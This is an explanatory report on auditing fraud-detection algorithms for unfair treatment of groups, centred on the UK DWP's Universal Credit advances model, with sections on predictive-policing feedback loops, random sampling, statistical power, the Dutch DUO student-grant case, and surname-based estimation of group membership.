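| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | Lower threshold |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | Lower threshold |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 | Lower threshold, but a tiny group |
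| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 (not significant) | Inconclusive |
| Couples claiming jointly | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | Inconclusive |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 | Inconclusive |

Every difference in the table except the one marked is statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

The assessment gives only ratios, so an example with invented base rates helps show how large the differences are. Suppose the model refers 100 of every 10,000 requests from people aged 35 to 44, and staff refuse 40 of those. It would then refer 280 of every 10,000 requests from people aged 55 to 65, and staff would refuse 65. The other 215 older applicants would have waited for a check in which staff found no reason to refuse them, compared with 60 in the younger group.

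The result for older applicants doesn't depend much on the choice of comparison group. The model referred people aged 55 to 65 about twice as often as those aged 45 to 54, and its referrals of the older group were correct about two-thirds as often. The 45 to 54 group also had a higher referral rate and a lower hit rate than people aged 25 to 34. The threshold for referral seems, on these figures, to fall steadily from middle age onwards.

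DWP advises caution about the results for applicants aged 66 and over, including the figure of 49.24. These applicants made up only 0.1 percent of the data, and they can get Universal Credit only through a younger partner or because DWP moved them from tax credits, an older benefit. Still, because the model can't refer more than 100 percent of any group, the ratio implies that it referred at most 1 ÷ 49.24, or about 2 percent, of requests from people aged 35 to 44.

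Like any result of the robust outcome test, the finding for older applicants depends on how risk is distributed. If organised fraudsters tend to invent applicants in their late thirties, that age group would contain a cluster of near-certain frauds, which would raise its hit rate even if the model applied the same threshold to everyone. This is a real possibility, since DWP warns that fraudsters misrepresent their circumstances and takes applicants' ages from the date of birth they enter. Staff may also be readier to believe older applicants, which would lower the recorded hit rate for them. Still, a lower threshold for older applicants is the most natural explanation, and the NAO likewise concluded that the model was over-referring people aged 45 and above.

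### When matching directions count as "good"

DWP used a different rule to interpret the same ratios. If a group's referral rate and correct-referral rate are both higher than the comparison group's, or both lower, DWP takes this as a sign of a "good" outcome. It reasons that the model has then referred the group at a rate consistent with the prevalence of fraud in that group. If one rate is higher and the other lower, DWP looks further.

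This rule and the robust outcome test both flag the same older groups. When the directions match, the result is inconclusive under the robust test, but DWP treats it as reassuring. DWP's reasoning fails because a hit rate depends on the threshold as well as on how common fraud is. In the earlier example of widely separated base rates, the outcome would have counted as good under DWP's rule even though group B faced the lower threshold.

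The rule can excuse a large disparity. The model's referrals of couples were correct less than a quarter as often as its referrals of single claimants. Under an ordinary outcome test, this would be a strong sign that the model refers couples on weaker evidence. DWP rated the result "good" because the model also referred couples slightly less often.

With the same invented starting point, the model would refer 100 of every 10,000 single claimants, and staff would refuse 40 of them. Of every 10,000 couples, it would refer 83, and staff would refuse 8. So 75 couples would face a fruitless check, compared with 60 single claimants, even though the model would refer fewer couples. This reversal occurs whenever the hit rate for single claimants is above about 21 percent.

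The gap in hit rates may be an innocent result of infra-marginality. Fraudsters might prefer to invent one person instead of two, which would put most of the near-certain frauds among single claimants. The published ratios can't distinguish this from a lower threshold for couples. They also can't settle the question for people who reported an illness, whom the model referred much less often and less accurately than other claimants. But DWP's rule affected how it promised to retrain the model. DWP said it wanted to reduce disparities related to age and nationality, and it left out couples and people with an illness.

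### Two explanations for the nationality figures

The model referred non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals, and staff refused about the same share of referrals in each group. DWP and the NAO describe the same pair of numbers differently. In one passage DWP calls the two refusal rates "equivalent". In another it says the rate for non-UK nationals was "reduced", and gives this as a reason for retraining. The NAO says the model over-referred non-UK nationals.

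The numbers could result from either equal treatment or a severe double standard. Group A is the same in both scenarios in the table below and faces a threshold of 30 percent.

| True risk | Group A, both worlds | Group B, fair world | Group B, unfair world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | none | none | 100 people |
| 40% | 100 people | 200 people | none |
| 20% | 100 people | none | 100 people |
| 5% | 800 people | 800 people | 800 people |
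| Threshold | 30% | 30% | 15% |
| Selected | 100 (10%) | 200 (20%) | 200 (20%) |
| Violations found | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| Hit rate | 40% | 40% | 40% |

In both worlds, Group B has twice A's selection rate and the same hit rate. In the fair world, B has more people at 40 percent risk. In the unfair world, the agency checks members of B whose risk is 20 percent but not members of A with the same risk. The auditor can't distinguish the two worlds by the total amount of fraud either, because 120 members of B commit a violation in each.

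The hit rate among the least risky people selected distinguishes the two worlds. In the fair world it is 40 percent for both groups, but in the unfair world it is 20 percent for B and 40 percent for A. DWP could look for such a gap by comparing refusal rates for UK and non-UK nationals whose scores barely put them in the high-risk class. DWP has those scores because the model produces a probability for every request.

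The nationality figures are weak evidence of a lower threshold for non-UK nationals. When two groups' risk distributions have the monotone likelihood ratio property, a group that an agency selects more often under an equal threshold will usually also have a higher hit rate, but non-UK nationals did not have one. (The fair world lacks this property because B has nobody at 20 percent.) The evidence is weak because a ratio that doesn't differ significantly from 1 could still be slightly above it.

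The evidence is weaker still because DWP counts a referral as correct if an employee refuses the advance, and a refusal doesn't prove fraud. According to the NAO, people the model over-refers are more likely to have to find and supply extra evidence. Someone whose documents are abroad may find that harder. If 10 of the 80 apparent violations in group B came from honest applicants who couldn't produce a document in time, B's real hit rate would be 35 percent, and the robust outcome test would indicate a double standard.

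Honest non-UK nationals bore more of the burden of checks, whatever the thresholds were. If staff decided every referral correctly, the share of requests that were honest but still sent for a check was at least 2.27 times as high for non-UK nationals as for UK nationals.

### Staff who don't know that the model sent the case

Marta's caseworker saw her score and two reasons for suspecting her, but DWP's staff don't see a risk rating or any sign that the model referred the request. The department also mixes in a sample of requests that the model considered low risk, so that staff can't assume every case is suspicious.

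This is a sensible guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily. It also makes the refusal figures more useful to an auditor. If staff knew the scores and deferred to them, a high score would lead to a refusal whether or not there was fraud, and the model would appear to have been right. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an internal analysis from February 2024 did not mention automation bias and DWP did not answer questions about it.

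Hiding the model's role has limits, though. DWP's staff review all the relevant information, which presumably includes the applicant's age and may include nationality, so they can still apply different standards to different groups. Because they don't know which referrals came from the model, they also can't correct for its known weaknesses, for example by discounting its referral of a 60-year-old if it over-refers people of that age. And no precaution at this stage changes whom the model refers.

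### The department's defence and its critics

DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination" and that it was reasonable to keep using the model. It argues that doing nothing would let fraudsters take public money, while checking everyone would delay every honest claimant. A human makes each decision, and refused applicants can apply again. The median delay for applicants the model referred and staff approved was one day. DWP also found the model 2.9 times as effective at identifying fraud as random selection.

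That last figure is an average over all claimants, so the model could be far less effective for some of them, as the age figures suggest. Similarly, a median delay of one day means that half the approved applicants waited a day or less. It doesn't show how long the slowest cases took, or whether they came disproportionately from one group.

The financial case for the model is modest. In a letter to the MPs who scrutinise public spending, DWP's most senior civil servant reported that the model had directly saved less than £5.0 million in three years (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). Staff had rejected around 7,000 of the requests it identified, so each refusal saved about £700 at most on average. DWP says the model also contributed to a larger fall in fraud, but it has only rough estimates of that fraud, which range from £20 million to £85 million in 2021–22 and from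 £0 to £60 million in 2024–25. These ranges overlap, and Schofield acknowledged that DWP has no formal programme of random enquiries to measure fraud in advances precisely.

Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall that the small savings raised questions about whether the tool was proportionate. DWP would not say whether the model had saved more than it cost. An agency that defends a disparity in enforcement as necessary to catch fraud should be able to show how much fraud it catches.

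Critics have also objected to how little DWP tested and how late it published the results. The February 2024 analysis had already found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. DWP released it to the Public Law Project under freedom of information law, but with so much blacked out that readers couldn't tell which age groups the model treated worse. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* describes an earlier NAO report, which said DWP was running a weekly fairness analysis because of some evidence of bias towards selecting older claimants. The Stack's *Don’t worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs* reports that MPs had asked to see DWP's results "in confidence if necessary".

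Some of DWP's earlier explanations fit the 2025 figures poorly. In its February 2024 analysis, DWP expected disparities for people aged 25 and over and for disabled people, because both characteristics are linked to higher Universal Credit payments. But in 2024–25 the model referred people under 25 more often than those aged 25 to 44. It also referred people who reported an illness much less often than others, although illness is only a rough guide to disability.

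Of the characteristics that DWP considers legally protected, the 2025 assessment measured only age. DWP says nationality is not a protected characteristic, although the Equality Act 2010 defines race to include nationality. DWP had too little data to test for race or sex. Amnesty International told MPs that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination" and may be treating this as an excuse.

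### Nationality as an input

The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights that European citizens living in the UK have under the Brexit agreements, looked into the nationality figures and closed the matter in August 2026 without further action. The IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) says that DWP showed the IMA classified information, some of it during a site visit, and that this assured the IMA that nationality, "or similar", is not a risk factor in the model.

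This assurance rules out raising an applicant's score explicitly because of nationality. A double standard is still possible, as it is in Marta's department, where the software never receives anyone's group either. DWP's model could overstate foreign nationals' risk if some feature of a claim, such as a short address history, were a good sign of fraud for UK nationals but normal for people who have recently arrived. "Or similar" may mean that DWP also excluded obvious proxies like country of birth, but a model can combine many innocuous details into a proxy for nationality.

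The IMA went further and concluded that the European citizens it protects face no increased risk of disadvantage from the model. That is hard to reconcile with a referral rate 2.27 times as high for non-UK nationals. The classified data may show that Europeans fare better than other foreign nationals, whom DWP's published figures put in the same group, or the IMA may not consider a one-day delay a disadvantage. Readers can't tell which explanation is right without access to the data.

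### Retraining and a narrow answer to Parliament

DWP said in its December 2025 transparency record that it retrains the model if performance drops significantly or a fairness assessment finds disparities. The July 2025 assessment had already found disparities. In April 2026, Trendall reported that DWP would give details of the retraining in an "effectiveness assessment" later that year. DWP wrote to the Public Accounts Committee about that assessment on 10 July, and the committee published the *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) on 3 September. The 2024–25 ratios still appear to be the latest public breakdown by age and nationality.

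Retraining could improve those ratios without removing a double standard. DWP wants the two measures to become more consistent, and its rule requires only that they point in the same direction. If the new model raised the hit rate for people aged 55 to 65 just above that of the comparison group, their result would become "good" even if the model still referred them at a lower level of risk. Hit rates near the cut-off would be a better measure of success.

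In October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, what proportion staff upheld, and what the rates were for each protected characteristic. According to the reply in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), DWP does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". The reply gave no rates. Yet Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2025) records that a minister told Parliament in July 2025 that the advances model was the only machine-learning model DWP was using at scale.

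Both answers can be accurate. The model refers a request for an advance to an employee who decides whether to pay it, and DWP may not call that a fraud investigation. Spencer asked about fraud investigations, and the model doesn't refer requests directly to that stage. It would have been much harder for DWP to answer this way if Spencer had asked how many advance requests the model classed as high risk and how many of those requests staff refused, because DWP had already calculated both rates for its fairness assessment.

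### Targeted Case Reviews

DWP is now testing AI on a much larger programme, Targeted Case Review, which checks whether people already on Universal Credit are receiving the right amount. The programme began in February 2022 with seven staff. By March 2025 it had around 6,000 staff and had reviewed 1.15 million claims, saving an estimated £581 million. DWP hopes to save £13.6 billion by March 2030. Researchers at York Law School examined claimants' experiences of the reviews and, in September 2026, published proposals for making them fairer, according to Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review*.

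The NAO found that reviewers had found errors in a smaller share of cases than DWP expected, so the department has reason to want better selection. Civil Service World's *Fraud and error* had reported that DWP was developing and testing four more machine-learning models. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported that the department was testing a model to choose claims for review. DWP says staff will make all the decisions, while researchers warn that some claimants could be at a disadvantage.

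If DWP runs the new model alongside its existing selection method, an auditor could compare how each treats older claimants and foreign nationals. The comparison would need a clearer definition of a hit than the advances model has. A review can find that DWP is paying someone too much or too little, or that there may be fraud. If DWP counts all of these as hits, a group that it often underpays will have a high hit rate. That could hide that the model also sends the group for review on weaker suspicion of overpayment than other groups.

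## Random checks, unseen violations and sample sizes

The refusal rates DWP published by group cover only the requests its model referred. DWP approves the rest automatically unless another control stops them, so its ordinary records can't show how many of the unreferred requests were fraudulent. An agency discovers violations only among the people it checked, which is known as the selective labels problem.

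A group's overall violation rate combines the people the agency checked with those it didn't:

Pr(Y = 1) = Pr(D = 1) × Pr(Y = 1 | D = 1) + Pr(D = 0) × Pr(Y = 1 | D = 0)

The agency can calculate every factor except the last, the violation rate among people it did not check. Suppose groups A and B each have 10,000 members and 300 violations. An agency checks 200 members of A and finds 50 violations, and checks 1,000 members of B and finds 150. Its records contain three times as many violations for B as for A, although the groups break the rules equally often. They omit the 250 violations it missed in A and the 150 it missed in B.

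### How retraining entrenches an early tilt

If an agency retrains its software on such records, its earlier choices about whom to check affect the later ones. In this example, groups A and B have 10,000 claims each, and every claim has a 10 percent risk of a violation. The department can check 1,000 claims a year, and out of habit it starts with 400 from A and 600 from B. Each year it retrains its model on all 20,000 claims, treating every unchecked claim as free of violations. It then moves 100 checks to the group with the higher recorded violation rate.

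| Year | Checks on A | Checks on B | Violations recorded in A | Violations recorded in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 600 | 40 | 60 |
| 2 | 300 | 700 | 30 | 70 |
| 3 | 200 | 800 | 20 | 80 |
| 4 | 100 | 900 | 10 | 90 |
| 5 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 100 |

By the fifth year, the department checks nobody in A. An outcome test wouldn't detect the tilt toward B, because both groups have a hit rate of 10 percent as long as the department checks both. A benchmark test would detect it, but the department could reply that it has more violations on record for B. Even if the department merely divided its checks in proportion to recorded violations, the split would stay at 400 for A and 600 for B indefinitely.

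The mistake is treating unchecked claims as clean. Training only on checked claims avoids this and would give the correct 10 percent for each group in this example. But the model then has no examples of the kinds of claims the department never checks, so its scores for them are guesses.

### Simulations of predictive policing

Much of the research on this loop concerns predictive policing, in which software uses records of past crime to decide where to send patrols. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated the commercial system PredPol on drug crime in Oakland. In the simulation, PredPol kept sending officers back to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved away from the true pattern of drug use. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) then proved why this can happen.

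Ensign and colleagues model recorded crimes in two areas as red and black balls in an urn. Each day an officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the area of that colour. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. When crime is equally common in both areas, the long-run split of patrols depends on the starting records and luck. When officers find crime on 10 percent of visits to one area and 11 percent of visits to the other, the second area eventually gets all the patrols. Ensign and colleagues also simulated the two Oakland areas with the most recorded incidents. Based on estimated drug use, the busier area should have had 56.7 percent of the patrols, but its share moved towards 100 percent. Adding crimes that residents reported reduced the error but did not remove it.

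*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) gives a more mixed picture than the earlier work. It simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore under PredPol and under hot-spot policing, an older method that sends officers wherever past crime was densest. Both produced feedback loops. Over the 300 days, PredPol was more accurate and usually more even between Black and white neighbourhoods, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse in the long run. In some settings, policing tilted towards white neighbourhoods. The simulation treats Baltimore's recorded crimes as all the crime there was, which is a selective-labels problem.

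Semsar and colleagues also review a 2018 field trial by Brantingham and colleagues. It found no significant difference in arrests by race between days when an algorithm chose the hot spots and days when human analysts did, but it didn't examine the effects of long-term use. Another study they review, by Akpinar and colleagues, simulated crime in Bogotá and found that victims' reports can also skew the software's predictions, because people in some districts report fewer of the crimes they suffer.

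Ensign and colleagues proposed a correction in which the software discards 90 percent of the crimes officers discover in an area they visit 90 percent of the time, and 10 percent in an area they visit 10 percent of the time. An equivalent method keeps every record but gives it less weight the more often police visit the area. Neither method works for an area that police never visit, just as no adjustment can recover the outcomes of claims that a department never checks.

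### A lottery over the whole pool

The remedy is to check a small number of cases at random, whatever their score. Every case in the pool needs a known, nonzero chance of selection. The staff doing the checks shouldn't know which cases were chosen at random, because they might search those cases less thoroughly, and the department would then underestimate how many violations its model misses.

A simple lottery over the 40,000 claims in Marta's department would be inefficient, because only about 50 of 1,000 random checks would fall on the 2,000 flagged claims. Stratified sampling divides the pool into parts and runs a separate lottery in each. The department might check 500 flagged claims and 500 unflagged ones, then weight each result by the number of claims in the pool that it represents.

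| | Claims in the pool | Random checks | Violations found | Each check stands for | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 500 | 200 | 4 claims | 800 |
| Not flagged | 38,000 | 500 | 10 | 76 claims | 760 |
| All claims | 40,000 | 1,000 | 210 | | 1,560 |

Without the weights, the violation rate would appear to be 21 percent. The correct estimate is 1,560 ÷ 40,000, or 3.9 percent, and nearly half the violations are in claims that the software didn't flag. In general, if case i has a chance πᵢ of a random check, the estimate for a pool of N cases is

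(1/N) Σ Yᵢ / πᵢ

with the sum taken over the randomly checked cases. The second row depends on only 10 violations, so the number in unflagged claims could plausibly be anywhere from about 400 to 1,400.

Extra random checks near the cut-off can test directly for a double standard. In Marta's department, the software never flags group A claims that score about 0.22. If the department checked some of them at random, it would find violations in about 22 percent. It would find the same rate among group B claims that score about 0.33, which the software always flags.

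DWP already samples at random on a large scale, and the IRS audits some tax returns at random too. According to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026), DWP uses statistical sampling to measure fraud and error across five or six entire benefits each year. In 2025–26 the sampling covered 91 percent of its benefit spending. DWP's published estimates separate fraud from mistakes by claimants and officials, but its fairness assessment counts any refused advance as a correct referral.

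Randomly selected cases can still be misclassified. The National Audit Office objects that DWP blames claimants for some overpayments caused by undeclared income from other benefits, even though its own records show that income. An auditor comparing groups would need to reclassify those cases, or a group that often receives several benefits would seem more error-prone than it is.

### The control sample for benefit advances

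Advances have no such measurement programme, and Schofield told MPs that DWP infers the level of fraud in them from its wider statistics. But the low-risk requests that DWP mixes in with the model's referrals amount to a small random check. According to DWP's fairness assessment, the department picks them at random and combines them "in equal proportions" with a random sample of high-risk requests. DWP bases its claim that the model is 2.9 times as effective as random selection on a comparison with this combined sample.

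The obvious reading is that half the combined sample is high risk and half low risk. Let h and l be the shares of high-risk and low-risk requests that staff refuse. The model's advantage would then be

h ÷ [(h + l) / 2] = 2h / (h + l)

This can't exceed 2, even if staff refused no low-risk requests, so "in equal proportions" must mean something else. DWP may have drawn the same fraction of each class, such as one request in a hundred, or drawn equal numbers and then reweighted them. Either way, the combined sample would represent the whole pool, and a figure of 2.9 would be possible.

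If that is right, the model finds only a small part of the fraud. The published age ratios imply that it refers at most 2 percent of requests in the largest age group and no more than 2.8 times that rate in any other group of significant size, which comes to at most about 4 percent of all requests. It would refer fraudulent requests at 2.9 times its overall rate, so it would pick out at most about 12 percent of the requests that staff would refuse if they reviewed every one.

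DWP could settle the matter by publishing the sample sizes and weights. It could also publish refusal rates for the low-risk sample by age and nationality, which would show whose fraud the model tends to miss. DWP withholds from its transparency record how widely it uses the model and the details of the model's data. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the department includes the random low-risk requests when it retrains the model. Including them would help break the feedback loop.

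### Working without random checks

An auditor without random checks can still calculate upper and lower limits on each group's violation rate. In the earlier example of the robust outcome test, Marta's department investigated 600 of group A's 30,000 claims and found 270 violations. Group A's overall rate would be 0.9 percent if none of the other claims contained a violation, and 98.9 percent if they all did. For group B, with 140 violations in 400 investigations out of 10,000 claims, the limits are 1.4 and 97.4 percent. The auditor can reasonably assume that unchecked claims are no riskier on average than checked ones, which lowers the upper limits to 45 percent for A and 35 percent for B. The two ranges still overlap, so the auditor can't say which group breaks the rules more often.

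Limits this wide can still be useful for comparing algorithms. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) studies whether an agency could replace its software with something at least as accurate for both groups and at least as fair. When accuracy is measured by classification errors and fairness by the gap in selection rates, the paper shows how to test this without assuming anything about how the agency chose whom to check. If the current software fails the test, the paper's method can construct a single alternative that makes fewer errors in both groups without widening the gap, whatever the missing outcomes are. This would be strong evidence that a disparity is avoidable, but it wouldn't show that the thresholds differ, because selection rates can differ under equal thresholds.

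To get exact estimates instead of limits, Liu and colleagues need two assumptions. The first is that, among cases with the same recorded details, those the agency checked are no more likely to contain violations than those it didn't. The second is that every kind of case has some chance of being checked and some chance of being skipped. Choosing cases by lottery satisfies both assumptions. Caseworkers may break the first by acting on facts they never record, which is also a problem for risk-adjusted regression, and software with a fixed cut-off breaks the second.

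Rambachan and colleagues (2025) offer a compromise for when unrecorded facts matter. According to Liu and colleagues, the method calculates limits on an algorithm's performance under different assumptions about how selection worked. An auditor can then see how strong an assumption the agency's defence requires.

### How many checks are enough

Auditors usually plan for a test at the 5 percent significance level with 80 percent power. If the two groups' rates are really equal, such a test wrongly reports a difference 5 percent of the time. If the rates differ by the amount the auditor planned for, it detects the difference 80 percent of the time. To compare rates p₁ and p₂, the number of cases needed in each group is roughly

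n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

For hit rates of 40 and 35 percent, the term in square brackets is 0.24 + 0.2275 = 0.4675, and the squared gap is 0.0025. The required sample is about 1,470 selected cases per group. Marta's department investigates only 400 claims from group B each year, so it would need nearly four years of data and would probably have changed its model by then.

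| What the auditor compares | Cases needed per group |
|---|---|
| Hit rates of 45% and 35% | About 370 |
| Hit rates of 40% and 35% | About 1,470 |
| Hit rates near the cut-off of 30% and 20% | About 290 |
| Violations in random checks, 3% and 2% | About 3,820 |

Halving the gap between the groups roughly quadruples the sample needed to detect it. Random checks of the whole pool need the largest samples, because violations are rare and the gap is only one percentage point. Checks near the cut-off need far fewer cases and test more directly whether the thresholds differ.

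The formula assumes that cases are independent, but several requests from the same person are not. For its fairness assessment, DWP therefore randomly kept one request from each claimant who had made more than one.

### Repeated tests and many subgroups

A 5 percent error rate applies to a single test. If an auditor tests fresh data every month and nothing is wrong, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 percent. With weekly tests, which DWP at one time ran, it is 93 percent.

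Testing many subgroups has the same effect. An auditor who compares 20 subgroups, such as young foreign nationals or older couples, has a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. The simplest correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 20 uses 0.25 percent instead of 5 percent. To detect the difference between hit rates of 40 and 35 percent, the auditor would then need about 2,790 cases per group instead of 1,470. Small subgroups may never have that many, so choosing a few important ones in advance is better.

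Multiple testing is a minor problem for DWP's published results. In its assessment, DWP made 16 comparisons and found 15 significant differences, while chance alone would produce about one.

*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) recommends that auditors choose the tests, groups, sample size and acceptable gap before they look at any data. Otherwise an auditor who wants to find a disparity, or an agency that wants to hide one, could keep trying definitions until one gives the desired result.

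### When a finding of equality is justified

DWP described its refusal rates for UK and non-UK nationals as "equivalent" because their ratio, 0.97, was not significantly different from 1. But a test can miss a difference because the sample is too small, as well as because the rates are close, so an agency that checked very few people would nearly always pass.

Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The auditor first sets a margin, the largest acceptable gap, and the agency passes only if the data show that the true gap is smaller. At the 5 percent level, the whole 90 percent confidence interval for the gap must lie within the margin. Huang and Hooker allow three verdicts: pass if the interval is entirely inside the margin, fail if entirely outside, and "insufficient information" if partly inside.

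Suppose the acceptable gap in hit rates is 5 percentage points, and an auditor finds violations in 40 percent of group A's checks and 38 percent of group B's.

| Checks per group | 90% interval for the gap, in points | Ordinary test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | −3.7 to 7.7 | No significant difference | Insufficient information |
| 2,000 | −0.5 to 4.5 | No significant difference | Pass |
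| 20,000 | 1.2 to 2.8 | Significant difference | Pass |

With 400 checks, the auditor can't rule out a gap of more than 7 points, while with 20,000 the ordinary test detects a difference too small to matter. If the hit rates are equal at 40 percent, the auditor needs about 1,640 checks per group for an 80 percent chance of a pass. A pass shows only that the hit rates are close, and because of infra-marginality, the thresholds could still differ.

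Choosing the margin is a policy decision. DWP calls a disparity "notable" only if the ratio is below 0.80 or above 1.25, and those limits could serve as the margin. But DWP applies them to the estimated ratio and ignores the uncertainty around it. To justify the word "equivalent", it would have to show that the whole interval around 0.97 lies between those limits, and its published tables don't include the intervals.

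Regressions on a system's scores need a different formula for the margin of error, because the usual ones assume that outcomes vary by chance, while most scoring software always returns the same score for the same inputs. Huang and Hooker derived corrected formulas and applied them to quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois. In a test of whether a rating factor stood in for the racial make-up of a postcode area, the standard formula flagged none of the insurers, while the corrected one flagged 16.

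### The burden on innocent people

Most people who face a random check have done nothing wrong. Distinguishing a 2 percent violation rate from a 3 percent rate would take 7,640 random checks across the two groups, and about 7,450 of them would find nothing. A check typically delays an honest applicant's advance by a day, but it could leave someone like Marta without her housing allowance for weeks.

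A small lottery increases this burden by less than the number of innocent people it checks, because the targeted checks it replaces also fall on many innocent people. Suppose Marta's department replaced the 100 weakest flags among its 1,000 yearly investigations with 100 cases chosen by lottery. About 25 of the dropped cases would contain violations, compared with about 4 of the lottery cases. The department would catch roughly 21 fewer violations a year, and 21 more innocent people would face a check. In return, it would begin to learn what its software misses.

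The larger samples can themselves be unfair. Checking 3,820 members of each group would mean investigating 38 percent of group B's 10,000 claims but 13 percent of group A's 30,000. An audit meant to find out whether the department singles out group B would therefore check B's members three times as often. The department could instead check both groups at the same rate and combine several years of results, or concentrate the lottery near the cut-off, where 290 checks per group may be enough. Police usually can't run a lottery, because a lawful search normally requires some reason to suspect the person.

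Agencies can also make the checks less harmful. Marta's department could keep paying the allowance while it investigates, and telephone anyone who doesn't answer its letter. It would have to do the same for the people its software flagged. Otherwise staff could tell which cases came from the lottery, and the results would no longer be comparable with those of ordinary checks.

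## Measuring disparities when group membership is not recorded

Every test so far requires the auditor to know which group each person belongs to, but many agencies don't have that information. The IRS doesn't record taxpayers' race, DWP had too little data to test its advances model for race or sex, and few agencies ask about religion or politics. Sometimes the law restricts what can be collected. US lenders, for example, generally may not collect an applicant's race except for mortgages, as Xin, Hooker and Huang explain in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026). An auditor without this information has to ask people which group they belong to, link the agency's files to someone else's records, or estimate membership from names and addresses.

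### Asking people

An agency can put a voluntary question about group membership on its application form, but some people will leave it blank. The blanks don't bias a comparison of selection rates as long as, within each group, the people the agency selects are as likely to have answered as the people it doesn't.

That condition can easily fail if the agency asks people about their group membership after making its selection. Marta's department flagged 4 percent of group A's 30,000 claims and 8 percent of group B's 10,000. Suppose it then surveys every claimant. Only half of B's flagged claimants reply, because they now distrust the department, while 80 percent of all other claimants do. The replies from B come from 400 flagged claimants and 7,360 others, so B's flag rate appears to be 5.2 percent, and the ratio of B's rate to A's drops from 2.0 to 1.3.

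The department would do better to ask people about their group membership before it scores anyone, and to store the answers where neither the software nor the caseworkers can access them.

### Linked records and the Dutch student grants

A national statistics office may already have the data on group membership that the agency lacks. It can match the agency's case list to its own records and send back only totals for each group. This is how the Netherlands obtained reliable figures on discrimination by DUO, the agency that pays student grants.

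DUO paid a grant to students who lived away from their parents, and its inspectors visited some of them to check that they did. Between 2012 and 2023, it used a simple score to help choose whom to check. Students scored higher if they were in vocational education, were younger, or lived near their parents. According to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025), the process affected more than 350,000 students. Migration background was not an input, but the education ministry said that students with a migration background tended to live closer to their parents (Times Higher Education, *Compensation call after students with ‘non-Dutch’ names targeted*).

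Erasmus Magazine's *Students with migrant background particularly affected in alleged DUO fraud cases* (2023) describes the survey of lawyers that brought the disparity to light. Journalists approached 70 lawyers, and 32 gave them information on 376 court cases. The lawyers said that the student had a migration background in 367 of those cases, or 98 percent. This was a poor measurement because fewer than half the lawyers replied and the cases covered only students who had gone to court, so nobody could calculate a selection rate from them. But the figure was alarming enough that the minister stopped using the algorithm and commissioned the accountancy firm PwC to investigate.

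PwC confirmed in March 2024 that the system discriminated indirectly. DutchNews.nl (2024) reports that PwC also found that DUO's staff had contributed, because they decided which students to examine more closely and carried out more checks in areas with many immigrants. But the evidence on students' backgrounds was still based on surnames and personal assessments at that point.

In May 2024, Statistics Netherlands supplied totals by migration background for more than 300,000 students to DUO and to Algorithm Audit, a non-profit organisation. Students of non-European descent had received more visits than others even when their risk scores were low, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). This benchmark test adjusts for the agency's risk score, so the remaining gap points to the choices of staff.

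Since the statistics office sent only totals, neither DUO nor Algorithm Audit learned any student's background. But an auditor can analyse only the breakdowns the office provides, using its definition of each group. Dutch statistics have traditionally defined migration background by where people and their parents were born, so they don't count the grandchildren of immigrants as having one.

Cursor's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection* reports that the government apologised in spring 2024 and that DUO replaced its risk profiles with random selection. Affected students were told to repay their grants, and there were calls to compensate them. In October 2024, a Dutch court ruled that evidence from an indirectly discriminatory control process is invalid, according to the timeline in Algorithm Audit's *DUO CUB*. The ruling weakened DUO's grounds for reclaiming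 money from the students it had checked.

### Estimating membership from names and addresses

Where nobody holds the missing information, researchers estimate it. The standard method in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines how common a surname is in each group with where each group lives. For two groups, Bayes' rule gives

Pr(B | s, a) = Pr(B | s) × Pr(a | B) ÷ [Pr(B | s) × Pr(a | B) + Pr(A | s) × Pr(a | A)]

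where s is the surname and a is the area in which the person lives.

Suppose 40 percent of people with Marta's surname belong to group B, and her neighbourhood is home to 2 percent of all B's members and 0.5 percent of A's. The probability that she belongs to B is then

0.40 × 0.02 ÷ (0.40 × 0.02 + 0.60 × 0.005) = 0.008 ÷ 0.011 = 0.73

A newer version of the method adds first names. If 2 in every 1,000 members of B and 4 in every 1,000 members of A have Marta's first name, multiplying B's term by 0.002 and A's term by 0.004 lowers her probability of being in B to 0.57.

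The calculation assumes that names and addresses are unrelated within each group. But relatives who share a surname often live near one another, so the formula may count some of the same evidence twice. The US Census Bureau's surname table also covers only surnames that appear at least 100 times, and it uses only a few racial categories.

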